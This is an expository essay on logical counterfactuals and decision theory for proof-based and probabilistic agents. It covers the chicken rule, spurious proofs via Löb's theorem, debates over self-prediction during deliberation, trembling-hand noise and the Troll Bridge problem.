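A real program has to stop searching eventually. Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) makes the limit depend on the problem. After reaching proofs of length L, the agent continues to length 10^L before it decides. The extra search gives it time to find the correct proofs, which expose a spurious one. Slepnev expected this to handle simple cases such as Newcomb's problem, but the agent still fails when the spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than the correct ones. Its success also depends on how the world program is written, because two programs that return the same amount can require proofs of very different lengths.

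The chicken rule also works in a bounded search. *Threatening to do the impossible* (2023) describes an agent that considers one action at a time and goes through proofs in order of length. It stops searching on an action when it proves what payoff the action would bring, but if it first proves that it doesn't take the action, it takes the action. Suppose the shortest proof of a payoff for some action has length n. As long as the proof system is consistent, it has no proof of length n or less that the agent doesn't take the action. Such a proof would make the agent take the action, and the system could prove this by retracing the agent's finite run, which would be a contradiction. The agent can rule out longer proofs that it doesn't take the action by searching for them up to length n + 100.

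This rule prevents the agent from proving that it won't take an action and then deriving any conclusion at all about that action's payoff, at least in proofs up to that length. The post acknowledges that a shorter proof of some other kind could still produce a spurious verdict. It also jokingly suggests that people try the rule themselves, so that someone who is walking past a lake and concludes that she would definitely never jump in has to jump in immediately.

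Nesov replied that the chicken rule dated from 2011 and that versions in provability logic, the logic of statements about what is provable, don't need it. Fallenstein's *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) is a tutorial on translating the oracle agents into that logic. The translated agent typically checks the best outcomes first, as Soares and Fallenstein's does, so the order of its search still creates the threat.

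### Objections to playing chicken

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unattractive because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own program. The agent never triggers the rule, so deleting it seems harmless, but without it the agent might be able to prove statements that lead it to take the $5.

The rule can also interfere with cooperation in the game described earlier, in which two players each cooperate or defect, if their programs differ only in which action step 1 checks first. The proof system can't prove its own consistency. If it were inconsistent, every sentence would have a proof, and each player would take the first action it checked, so one would defect while the other cooperated. The system therefore can't prove that the players make the same move. The player that checks defection first finds no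 provable payoff for defecting and gives up at step 2, although two exact copies would have cooperated.

A more serious problem arises when the payoff depends on what is provable. Suppose that leaving an envelope pays $5. Taking it pays $10, unless the proof system proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it is empty. A sound system never proves this about an agent that plays chicken, so the envelope contains $10. But the agent leaves it. Another argument from Löb's theorem lets the system prove that if the agent takes the envelope, it does so because the system had proved that it wouldn't. The agent concludes that taking the envelope pays nothing. The chicken rule stops the system from ruling the action out, but the only scenario in which the agent can imagine taking the envelope is one where the rule has fired. (This world breaks Benson-Tilsen's assumption that only the action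 matters.)

Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows that an agent can reach a misleading verdict without refuting the action at all. Action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise it takes action 2. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, action 1 ought to be worth 10. But Peano arithmetic proves that it pays 0, as follows:

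1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 10.
3. Peano arithmetic can verify that this proof exists. It therefore also proves that the agent takes action 1 and that the world pays 10.
4. The world pays 10 for action 1 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency.
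5. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, which contradicts step 1.
6. So if the agent takes action 1, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and the payoff is 0.

The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Peano arithmetic doesn't prove that the agent avoids action 1, so a chicken rule would have nothing to react to. Eisenstat blames step 2, which reasons backward from the act to the proof search that caused it. Surgery on a causal graph would block that step, but nobody has an equivalent operation for logic. (The Troll Bridge problem has the same structure.)

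The example also counts against Garrabrant's conjecture that proof length could separate real counterfactuals from spurious ones. If the agent searches only for proofs up to length n, the misleading proof is short, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. Peano arithmetic can still prove that action 1 pays 10, through a proof that traces the agent's computation and shows that it takes action 2. But every proof that action 1 pays 10 is longer than n, because the agent would take action 1 if it found one.

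### Hiding the agent's program from itself

All of these failures require an agent that reasons about the program making the choice. Some proposals avoid this by replacing that program with a variable. The world program takes an agent as its input, and the agent has a pointer to itself that it can replace. To evaluate taking the $10, the agent builds a modified copy of itself that takes the $10 in this one situation and otherwise behaves as before, then proves what payoff that copy gets. The copy doesn't search for proofs before making this choice, so the argument from Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The agent proves that the copy that takes the $10 gets 10 and the copy that takes the $5 gets 5.

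The idea fits the way people usually think about their options. A professor wondering whether to slash his own tires wants to know what would happen if he slashed them now, in the parking lot. He could instead reason like the agent in Drescher's example of the numbered actions. He is sensible, so if he slashed them, he would have an excellent reason, perhaps that the car has gone into a river and he needs the air in the tires to breathe.

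Critics reply that this is causal decision theory again, since building the modified copy means intervening on the agent's output. That makes no difference in Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs whatever agent the world program receives, because the modified copy then determines both the prediction and the choice, and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. But if the predictor runs a separately written program that gives the same answers, modifying the agent doesn't change the prediction, and two-boxing again looks $1,000 better.

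Proof-based agents can do better in that case because they reason about their actual program. Slepnev was asked what his first agent added to the simple method of replacing every call to agent() with a constant. He answered "Admittedly, not much", except that the agent would notice a different program that provably returns the same value. Benson-Tilsen considers evaluating a range of substitute programs, which would give correct payoffs in the theorem's simple worlds, but rejects this for the same reason. The aim was to understand agents that can recognize their own copies by logical deduction.

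A self-pointer can also fail against an opponent who reads programs. Suppose the opponent cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on the opponent's own. It sees that the modified copy cooperates no matter what, so it defects. The agent therefore expects defection whichever copy it tries, so it defects too, although its real program might have earned the opponent's cooperation. A defender of self-pointers can add the assumption that other parties treat a choice fixed in advance exactly like one reached by deliberation. That may be reasonable to want from other agents, but the agent can't make them comply.

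In *Consequentialist Formal Systems*, Nesov (2012) looked for a solution by questioning the usual split between a part of the agent that only makes inferences and a part that chooses, but called the result "half-baked". Benson-Tilsen suggests instead that if agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs have to limit their self-knowledge, it may be better to study agents that don't know every consequence. These agents would use probabilities in place of proofs. They would still get 0/0 when evaluating any action they had given probability zero. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability zero, but this might only make those probabilities infinitesimal.

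## Whether an agent can hold probabilities about a choice it is still making

A program that will take the $10 can be unsure of this while it is still working out what to do. Yudkowsky defends timeless decision theory partly by appealing to this uncertainty. He accepts that a fixed procedure facing a fixed problem has only one possible output, so every option but one is logically impossible. The agent has to imagine the impossible options to make its choice, but it doesn't yet know which ones they are. He argues that even an agent that can guess its decision doesn't know it as a logical fact if it admits "the tiniest possibility that thinking will change her answer". He thinks an "infinitesimal chance" of this is enough to keep the supposition that it will choose differently from being visibly inconsistent.

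Yudkowsky argues that deliberation is worthwhile even when logic has already settled its output, because what happens depends on what people decide. Their decisions in turn depend on how they compare their options, including the ones they were never going to take. He contrasts our world with an imagined one where an alien author has written history in advance and hidden machines push events back into line whenever somebody departs from the script. Deciding differently there would change nothing, but our world, as far as he knows, has no such machines.

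### When the agent finds out early

Suppose that Fiona, the agent who follows functional decision theory, proves from her own code that she will one-box in Newcomb's problem. Her ranking of the options doesn't change, because surgery on the decision node doesn't use her forecast. But Yudkowsky's defense no longer applies to her. When she supposes that her output is "two-box", she imagines a world she knows to be impossible, which is what he criticized causal agents for doing.

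Fiona still has an advantage over the causal agent, which imagines one program giving two different outputs. She is wrong only about which output the program gives. This is a reason to prefer her way of supposing, but it doesn't depend on her ignorance, so it would hold even if she had no chance of changing her mind.

A trustworthy predictor might also tell an agent what the agent will do. The announcement then becomes one of the agent's inputs, so it has to be true of an agent that has heard it. An agent that evaluates the $5 and $10 bills by surgery takes the $10 whatever it hears, so a truthful predictor can't announce that this agent will take the $5. The announcement can change the choice of an agent that considers only the options it thinks possible. If this agent hears that it will take the $5 and fully believes this, it stops considering the $10 and takes the $5, which makes the announcement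 true. If an agent always does the opposite of what it hears, a truthful predictor can't tell the agent which bill it will take.

For an agent that conditions on its actions, a tiny chance of changing its mind also achieves less than it seems to. Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure that it will take the $10. The remaining one in a million covers cases where further thought reveals that the $5 bill is a collector's item worth $100. Given that it takes the $5, the agent expects $100. The division now has a result, but that result is the value of having discovered a good reason to take the $5, and the agent has discovered no such reason. If it acts on the figure anyway, it gets $5. (If the chance is literally infinitesimal, meaning smaller than every positive fraction, ordinary probability theory has to record it as zero, and the division fails again.)

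### The betting argument

Philosophers also disagree about whether people can predict a choice while they are making it. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, describes a weak thesis, that a person who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of zero or one. He distinguishes it from a strong thesis, that she doesn't give them any probabilities at all. Yudkowsky's defense needs something like the weak thesis. Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong one in the 1970s, and Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, says Spohn helped persuade him that assigning probabilities to one's options "ought to be disallowed".

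The best-known argument for the strong thesis starts by measuring probabilities with bets. Suppose an agent is equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a ticket that pays $200 if some event happens. Its probability for the event is then the ratio of price to prize, 90/200 or 45%, regardless of how large the two amounts are.

Spohn pointed out that whether an agent accepts a bet on its own action depends on the size of the gain, not on the betting ratio. In Rabinowicz's illustration, an agent prefers action B to action A, but would switch to A for a gain of more than 4. A ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 if the agent does A offers a gain of 5, so the agent buys it, does A and comes out ahead. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio but offers a gain of only 2, so the agent turns it down. If a probability is a betting ratio, the agent therefore has no probability for A.

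Rabinowicz agrees that the agent has no betting ratio for A, but he rejects the last step. The agent was unlikely to do A before it was offered the ticket. The offer gave it a reason to do A, which changed the probability the bet was meant to measure. Hájek makes the same point in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* with an example that isn't a choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would still be awake at 5 a.m., and his confidence would drop. It doesn't follow that he had no probability for falling asleep before the bet.

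Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would leave the agent's motives alone. The agent commits itself to a bet on A with price C and prize S, with no idea whether it will have to buy the ticket or sell it. If its probability for A is p, then

Buying is worth pS − C

Selling is worth C − pS

A cautious agent that looks only at the worse case accepts the bet if neither value is negative, which is true only when p = C/S, so the terms it accepts reveal p. Rabinowicz admits that an agent would very rarely be completely ignorant of which side it will get, and any hint gives it a motive again. The bet is still a counterexample to the betting argument's claim that no bet could track a probability for one's own action.

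### Would the probabilities do any harm?

Hájek sets out a further argument of Levi's. If a rational agent has probabilities for its options, it must be certain that it will choose rationally, so it gives every inferior option a probability of zero. Levi counts an option as available only if the agent thinks it might choose that option, so the inferior options are unavailable and the rules of rational choice have nothing to rule out. But those rules do sometimes rule options out, so the agent can't have probabilities for its options.

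Hájek replies that a rational agent needn't be certain of its own rationality, and that someone who is sure she will order the red wine is still able to order the white. He adds that an agent can be certain it will choose the best option without yet knowing which one is best. If it could see the answer immediately, it would have nothing to deliberate about. A program partway through its calculation may likewise have the information that it returns the highest-valued action long before it has computed which action that is.

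Spohn also thought the probabilities were useless, since a person chooses the option she likes most, "be its probability as it may". Rabinowicz answers that even if they were useless, that would be no reason to discard them. Someone who estimated last week how likely she was to accept a job still has the same evidence when she starts to decide. The estimates can also save effort, because she doesn't need to think much about an unattractive option that she will almost certainly reject.

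Denying that an agent can have probabilities for its own choices creates problems too. Hájek imagines having a twin who he believes will choose exactly as he does. If he can't have a probability for his own choice, he can't have one for his twin's either. By the same reasoning, an agent facing a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem could have no opinion about whether the opaque box is full. Hájek also imagines forming probabilities about what an unidentified person will decide, then discovering that he is that person. It would be odd if the probabilities vanished at that moment.

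Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, goes further and makes these probabilities part of causal decision theory. His example comes from the philosopher Andy Egan. You are aiming a gun at a king whose death would bring a golden age. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they miss, but it also gives 70% of them the nerve to shoot. Only 10% of people without the lesion shoot, and they always hit. You belong to a group in which 30% have the lesion, so

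Value of shooting = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

This seems to favor shooting. But 75% of those who shoot have the lesion, so leaning toward shooting is evidence that you would miss. If the lesion becomes more than 50% likely, shooting is worth less than 0, and you start to lean the other way. That is evidence that you don't have the lesion, which makes shooting attractive again. Joyce thinks you should act only once this process settles, with the lesion 50% likely and both options worth 0. You may then rationally do either. If you keep the figures of 70% and 10% fixed, your probability of shooting at that point is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4.

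On Joyce's account, the probability you assign to shooting is a prediction while you are deliberating. Once you reach equilibrium, it measures how strongly your motives favor shooting and is no longer a simple prediction. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* concludes that Joyce's disagreement with Levi is largely about terminology, namely whether an intention counts as a special kind of belief.

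A more substantial disagreement is about what the agent may do with these probabilities. The disputed thesis, as Vavova describes it, is that it is irrational, while deliberating, to take into account evidence or predictions about what you are likely to do. Joyce's agent takes them into account, whereas Yudkowsky's Andy has a forecast of his own choice but doesn't use it when deliberating.

### Which theories need these probabilities

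The strong thesis is most problematic for evidential decision theory, which divides by the probability of the action. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could have the conditional probabilities it needs without having a probability for the action. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, it could think that the opaque box is 95% likely to be full if it one-boxes and 5% likely if it two-boxes, without assigning a probability to either choice.

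This works only if the agent doesn't know too much. Suppose it also thinks it is 97% likely to one-box if the box is full and 7% likely if the box is empty. Together, the four figures imply that it will one-box with a probability of about 60%, even if it never explicitly made a forecast. An evidential agent that knows its own program has the opposite problem, since its forecast is exactly 0% or 100%. It therefore needs either the strong thesis to be false or a way to avoid the division, and it must satisfy the weak thesis whenever it divides.

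A causal agent can decide in Newcomb's problem without assigning probabilities to its own choice, but not in Egan's example, where the probability of the lesion depends on the probability of shooting.

The timeless agent and Dai's first updateless design can work under either thesis, because neither uses the probability of the output it is evaluating. An updateless agent that conditions on its policy must, like an evidential agent, give every policy a nonzero probability. For agents that search for proofs, the chicken rule enforces a version of the weak thesis.

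### Denying that there is a fact about the other options

Both theses concern what an agent may believe before it acts. A robot that learns its own program has a further problem after it acts. Suppose it runs program A and takes action X. Later it runs A on the observations it had at the time and finds that A outputs X. It remembers thinking that it could have taken action Y. If it was right, there should be a possible world where A outputs Y given those observations, but no such world is consistent. A claim about what would happen in such a world is called a logical counterfactual, and there are two proposals for doing without them.

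Counterfactual nonrealism holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. On this view, saying that the robot had several options means only that it was uncertain about its action while it was choosing. The robot can still choose as proof-based agents do, using statements such as "if I take X, I get at least $10", where "if" has the same weak sense that it has for those agents.

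These statements stop being useful once the robot knows what it does. It takes X, so every statement that begins "if I take Y" is true, however it ends. An observer with a faster computer, who knew from the start that the robot would take X, never had any useful statements about Y. This makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well. Making the better-informed observer the judge doesn't help, because that observer has nothing to compare X with.

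The proposal also has the problems of the weak "if", including spurious counterfactuals and the wrong answer in the Happy Dance problem. A nonrealist could instead use conditional probabilities and treat them as basic rather than as the result of a division, an approach Hájek has long favored for other reasons. Taking the $5 would then have a defined value even for an agent that is certain not to take it. But something other than the agent's ordinary probabilities would have to determine that value.

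Counterfactual mugging raises another difficulty, because the predictor pays according to what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. A thorough nonrealist has to say that there is no correct answer to that question, only whatever answer the predictor computes. A more moderate nonrealist can accept that what a program returns on an input it never receives is an ordinary mathematical fact, and deny only that the program could have returned something else on the input it did receive.

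### Supposing a different program

The other proposal, policy-dependent source code, lets the program change along with the action. One program can't carry out two policies, so if the robot had taken Y after reading its code, it would have been running a different program, B, and would have read that it was running B. The robot's mistake was to imagine taking Y while still finding that it ran A.

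This removes the contradiction. It also blocks the proofs that mislead an agent about an action it won't take, since those proofs rely on A not outputting Y, and an agent that takes Y isn't running A. Defenders of the proposal conclude that it doesn't need the chicken rule. But what the robot reads about itself now depends on what it does later, so the proposal must drop the usual assumption that observations depend only on earlier actions. The proposal best fits updateless decision theory, which compares whole policies.

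But many programs output Y, and the proposal doesn't determine which of them is B. To evaluate taking the $5, the agent might imagine a program that always takes the smaller bill, one that dislikes money, or one that is identical to A except in this one situation. The choice of B matters when somebody else reads the program, but not when there are just two bills on a table, since each of these programs ends up with $5. Defenders of the proposal grant that B is underdetermined. The natural repair is to change A as little as possible, which gives the modified copy used by agents with self-pointers. But that copy already had trouble with opponents who cooperate only with certain kinds of program.

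Imagining a different program also means imagining a different history, because somebody had to write that program. Suppose an agent has chosen many times between a left path, which has always paid $10, and a right path that would pay $5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite everything it has learned. The most plausible world containing such a program might be very unlike the real one, perhaps one where the right path pays $100. The agent would then go right because it expects $100, and would get $5.

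A defender of the proposal can reply that the alternative is even stranger. It's much easier to imagine that a program isn't a pure maximizer than that a true maximizer goes right when left is obviously better. But an agent that reasons this way treats its action as evidence about what kind of agent it is, as the evidential agent does in the smoking case. The proposal therefore avoids the impossible world by bringing back a kind of reasoning that timeless decision theory was meant to remove.

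### Advice for an agent or a design for one

Whether an agent can have a probability for its own choice also depends on the purpose of the decision theory, which may be to give advice or to describe how to build an agent. Recent work on updateless decision theory draws this distinction.

An adviser starts from the beliefs of a person who has to choose now. If that person hasn't made up her mind, she may well have probabilities between zero and one for choosing each option, and the adviser can use them even though a perfect reasoner with her brain would already know the choice. Lewis took this view when he said that decision theory should also apply to partly rational people who lack full knowledge of themselves.

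A designer who puts a procedure into a problem and looks at the results can ask whether the beliefs the problem supplies are accurate for an agent running that procedure. If the procedure takes the $10, an accurate forecast assigns zero probability to it taking the $5. The agent's ignorance of its own choice, which Yudkowsky's defense relies on, then seems to reflect an unfinished computation, and a designer may not want her agent's choices to depend on that.

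A designer could require the agent to predict accurately what follows each action, but not which action it will take. But a procedure that never takes the $5 never tests its prediction about what happens if it does. She could instead build a procedure that never takes an action its beliefs give a probability of zero. Whoever supplied those beliefs could then force it to take any action by giving all the others a probability of zero.

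In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz describes a robot that doesn't need the forecasts. It chooses among basic motor commands, one of which, X2, sends a current down a wire, which normally raises the left arm. The robot's database contains information about what X2 is likely to cause, such as the arm going up, or pressing against a wall if one is in the way, but nothing about what causes the robot to choose X2. The robot also assumes that all its commands are available, so it never has to consider whether it might be unable to choose one.

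This picture is literally false, since the robot's choices have causes like everything else. Schwarz thinks it is a useful fiction, and that evolution has probably given people something similar. It keeps them from reasoning backward from an action to the circumstances that would explain it. In his example, Jack can take a bus to town for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but that is no reason for him to hire it.

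A robot built like this could still use another part of its program to forecast its own behavior, for example to plan its day. Rabinowicz considers a similar division in people, with one part of the mind that predicts and another that chooses without access to the prediction. The claim that human deliberation works this way needs evidence, but a designer can build the division into a robot.

The division doesn't settle what the robot should do when a predictor has modeled it. The robot will one-box in Newcomb's problem only if the designer lists the predictor's forecast among the things that depend on the command.

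## What a small probability of breaking the rule does to the comparison

Instead of splitting a robot into a part that chooses and a part that predicts, a designer can try the simpler fix of allowing a small probability that the robot breaks its rule. If a faulty motor might make the arm close on the $5, the agent can condition on taking the $5 even though its rule is to take the $10.

*Embedded Agency* describes a common argument that the 0/0 arises only in idealized problems, because no physical system is perfectly deterministic. People who make this argument point out that an AI may know its source code perfectly but can't be equally sure of the hardware that runs it. They propose that the agent could add a little random noise to its actions, calculate the value of each one, and let the noise shrink to zero, much as calculus handles the 0/0 in the definition of a derivative.

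Defenders of the proposal also answer Drescher's example, in which an agent that always takes the best action infers too much from taking a worse one. If the agent thinks only that it *usually* chooses well, taking an action is mild evidence that the action is best. They say this evidence is equally strong whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels out of the comparison.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 that the difference between a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and a probability of 0 "should only rarely change our preferences over actions". He was discussing predictors that might make a mistake, but the principle also seems reasonable for agents that might break their own rule. If it holds, an agent can replace a zero probability that causes problems with a tiny one and expect sensible advice from its decision theory.

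### The agent that goes right only when it is damaged

*Embedded Agency* gives a counterexample in which an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it go right, but it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. The agent therefore expects going right to turn out badly, and goes left.

Suppose that going left is worth 5 and going right is worth 10, but that an agent that goes right because of damage also loses 100. Let d be the probability that damage makes the agent go right, and h the probability that it goes right while working properly. Given that it goes right, the probability that it is damaged is d/(d + h), so

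Value of going right = 10 − 100 × d/(d + h)

This is more than 5 only if d/(d + h) is below 0.05, so a sound choice of the right path must be more than 19 times as likely as a damaged one.

| Probability of going right through damage (d) | Probability of going right while sound (h) | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0 | −90 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0 | −90 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | −40 |
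| 1 in a million | 99 in a million | 9 |
| 1 in a trillion | 99 in a trillion | 9 |

The comparison depends on the relative probabilities of the causes that could make the agent go right. Making damage a million times less likely therefore doesn't change it if h shrinks in the same proportion.

This also means that letting the noise shrink to zero does not give a single value for going right. If h is always k times d, the value is 10 − 100/(1 + k), however small d becomes. Depending on k, the limit can be anything from −90 to nearly 10. A derivative exists only when every way of approaching the limit gives the same answer, so there is no derivative here.

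The agent's rule largely determines h. If agents choose by comparing conditional expectations and calculate that going right is worth −90, undamaged agents never go right. Then h is zero, and the agents that do go right get −90 on average. Experience won't correct the figure, because every agent that goes right really is damaged. An insurer forecasting the losses of agents seen on the right path should use −90, but it is the wrong figure for an undamaged agent choosing a path, because that agent would get 10 by going right.

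An agent with the opposite habit can have reason to keep it too. Suppose damage can also make an agent go left, at the same cost of 100. If the agent's rule leads it right, going right is worth about 10, and going left is worth 5 − 100 = −95 because only damaged agents do it. The agent therefore keeps going right, so an agent's choice may depend on which habit it starts with. The evidence from the two actions doesn't cancel out, because the unusual action is much stronger evidence of damage than the usual one.

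The proposal does work if the cause of the deviation has no other effect on the payoff. Suppose the agent's rule is to take the $10, but its hand occasionally picks up the $5 by mistake, in which case it gets $5. Conditioning on each action therefore gives values of $5 and $10, whether the hand slips once in a hundred times or with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Even a harmless slip can mislead the agent if somebody predicts its choice. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor knows what the agent's rule prescribes but can't foresee slips. If the rule prescribes one-boxing, the opaque box is full, and an agent that slips and two-boxes gets $1,001,000. If the rule prescribes two-boxing, the opaque box is empty, and an agent that slips and one-boxes gets nothing. Conditioning on the act makes two-boxing look $1,000 better in both cases.

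Once an evidential agent knows what its rule prescribes, acting differently would show only that it slipped, which is no evidence about what is in the box. It therefore makes the same choice as a causal agent. If the predictor could also foresee slips, a slip into two-boxing would mean the box was empty, and the evidential agent would one-box.

### Surgery with a chance of damage

Timeless decision theory reaches a different answer on the two paths because it sets the output of the agent's program and leaves the probability of damage alone. Suppose that the damage happens after the program has produced its output and sends the agent right whatever that output was. Then

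Setting the output to "right" = (1 − d) × 10 + d × (−90) = 10 − 100d

Setting the output to "left" = (1 − d) × 5 + d × (−90) = 5 − 95d

The output "right" has a higher value than the other output by 5 − 5d, where d is the probability of damage. This difference is positive unless damage is certain. If d is one in a million, "right" has a value of 9.9999 and the other output has a value of 4.999905.

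This calculation satisfies Yudkowsky's principle. Raising d from 0 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ changes each value by no more than 10⁻⁹⁸. For an agent that conditions on its action and never goes right while sound, the same increase changes the value of going right from undefined to −90.

The residual probability doesn't affect this result, since surgery would have valued the paths at 10 and 5 even with no chance of damage. The result depends on the graph, which has to show that the program's output doesn't cause damage. If the designer drew an arrow from "the program outputs *right*" to "the circuits are damaged", surgery would also favor going left.

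### Uncertainty around a spurious proof

Uncertainty about the world doesn't necessarily protect proof-based agents from spurious counterfactuals either. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that is 95% certain it is choosing between $5 and $10 can have the same problem within that 95%.

Suppose the agent works out what each action pays in each situation it might be in, then averages the results. In the other 5% of cases it correctly values the bills at 5 and 10. If it has a spurious proof that taking the $10 pays nothing in the ordinary case, its averages are

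Taking the $5 = 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 5 = 5

Taking the $10 = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

The agent takes the $5, which again makes the spurious statement about the $10 true, so the argument from Löb's theorem still works. The agent would avoid this mistake only if taking the $10 paid more than $100 in the unlikely situation.

Doubts about hardware can fail in the same way. An agent that gives its hardware a 95% probability of working can still prove the spurious statement on the assumption that it works. The proof is about what the program outputs, and the agent can reason about that with complete certainty even if it doubts that the machine will carry out the program.

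### Slips as part of the option

An agent can also make the chance of error part of each option before it compares them. Suppose it chooses which bill to *try* to take, and its hand closes on the other one with probability e. Then

Intending to take the $10 = (1 − e) × 10 + e × 5 = 10 − 5e

Intending to take the $5 = (1 − e) × 5 + e × 10 = 5 + 5e

Intending to take the $10 is better when the slip rate e is below one half and worse when it is above. At a slip rate of 1%, the expected values are 9.95 for intending to take the $10 and 5.05 for intending to take the $5. If every slip also reduced the payoff by 100, both expected values would fall by 100e and the ranking would stay the same.

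In this calculation, unlike in the case of the two paths, the probability of an error matters, and a tiny probability has a tiny effect. The agent considers what would follow from each intention, including possible slips, rather than what must have gone wrong for it to end up holding the $5.

But the slips give a probability to *taking* the $5, not to *intending* to take it. If the agent is certain that it will intend to take the $10, conditioning on intending to take the $5 gives 0/0 again. To get the value 5 + 5e, the agent must already have a way to evaluate an intention it won't form, such as surgery on the intention or a supplied table.

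Game theorists have a well-known version of this idea, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975. He tested a solution to a game by supposing that each player's hand might "tremble" and play an unintended move. A solution passes if every player's strategy remains a best reply for at least one way of letting the trembles shrink to zero. Different players tremble independently, and a tremble is not evidence that the player is irrational. The rules of the game specify the payoffs for every combination of moves, so the test doesn't have to supply the consequences of a move that a player would never intend. In some solutions, the strategies remain best replies under one pattern of trembles but not another, so the relative probabilities of different mistakes matter here too.

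Philosophers have another reason to treat intentions as the options. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) describes a case in which you are rewarded if you close your eyes unintentionally and punished if you close them on purpose. You can't make yourself close them unintentionally, so it is sensible to keep them open. But if the option is simply "my eyes close", the evidential and causal theories both give closing them a high expected utility, because if your eyes do close, it will probably be by accident. An agent that sets only the event, and not the decision behind it, leaves open whether the closing is intentional.

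Schwarz also considers the example of raising his arms. He gives a small probability to being paralyzed, or to being a brain in a vat with no arms to raise. Raising his arms rules out both possibilities. If he dislikes them enough, the option "I raise my arms" is rated higher because it excludes them, although wanting not to be paralyzed is no reason to raise one's arms. He can avoid this mistake by evaluating the *decision* to raise his arms, since he could make that decision even if his muscles had stopped working.

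Schwarz thinks this approach is on the right track but has several doubts about it. One concerns Richard Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman, who can adjust his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle so finely that he has thousands of options. "Decide to hit the target" doesn't distinguish these options. A description of the exact forces in his joints would, but he doesn't know those forces and couldn't knowingly decide on them.

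People can also be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have decided anything. Someone may lack the energy to make a decision, or a demon may intervene first. The same doubts apply to the damaged agent, because a cosmic ray might strike before the intention forms and cause the agent to *intend* to go right. If an undamaged agent never forms that intention, conditioning on it gives −90 again. Treating intentions as the options solves the problem only when the errors happen after the intention forms.

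Jeffrey proposed representing a choice by the probabilities it gives to the agent's possible actions. Intending to take the $10 would then be a probability of 1 − e for taking the $10 and e for taking the $5. Schwarz sees something deeply right in this, but finds it hard to explain how an agent's abilities and beliefs determine which sets of probabilities it can choose from. He suggests giving the agent a special proposition for each decision it can make. These propositions don't describe the decisions or anything else, including any bodies or circuits that could settle whether the agent is damaged. The agent still needs to know what to expect from each one.

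### Troll Bridge

A proof-based agent can reach a similar conclusion without a cosmic ray or a faulty hand, because it can't rule out that its own logic is unsound. AI researcher Abram Demski presents a problem of this kind in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying is worth 0. If Peano arithmetic, the system the agent uses for its proofs, is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge when the agent crosses, making crossing worth −10.

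Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent, however, crosses only if it proves that crossing leads to 10 or to 0. The argument in *Troll Bridge* shows that it never crosses:

1. Suppose that the agent crosses, and also that it can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. Since it crosses, it must have proved that crossing leads to 10 or to 0.
3. Peano arithmetic can verify that the agent crosses, so it proves two different payoffs for what happens. It is therefore inconsistent.
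4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10.
6. The agent can follow steps 1 to 5, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing leads to −10. It stays where it is.

The agent can imagine crossing only by imagining that its arithmetic is inconsistent, just as the other agent can imagine going right only by imagining that a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits.

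Probabilities make the similarity clearer. Suppose an agent gives a probability of q to arithmetic being inconsistent, in which case it would cross because it could prove anything. It gives a probability of s to stumbling across the bridge by accident while arithmetic is consistent, and it never crosses for any other reason. Conditioning on crossing gives

Value of crossing = 10 − 20 × q/(q + s)

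This is positive only if a harmless stumble is more likely than an inconsistency in arithmetic. If s is zero, crossing is worth −10 even when q is one in a trillion. An agent that held q fixed when supposing that it crosses would calculate a value of 10 − 20q, which is almost exactly 10.

On one reading, the agent is right to stay. It can reason that it would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. To prove that crossing yields 10, it would have to prove that the troll won't blow up the bridge, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. So the agent should expect the bridge to blow up if it ever finds itself crossing.

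*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows how this theorem follows from Gödel's first. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is equivalent, within the system, to the statement that the system can't prove G. The system can also prove that if it is consistent, it can't prove G. So if it proved its own consistency, it could prove that it can't prove G, and therefore prove G. By the first theorem, a consistent system can't prove G, so a system that proves its own consistency must be inconsistent.

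On this reading, the agent's refusal to cross is a sensible precaution. It has learned that it would cross only because of bad reasoning, so it distrusts any reasoning in favor of crossing. Similarly, someone who found an argument that she could never be mistaken might be right to distrust it.

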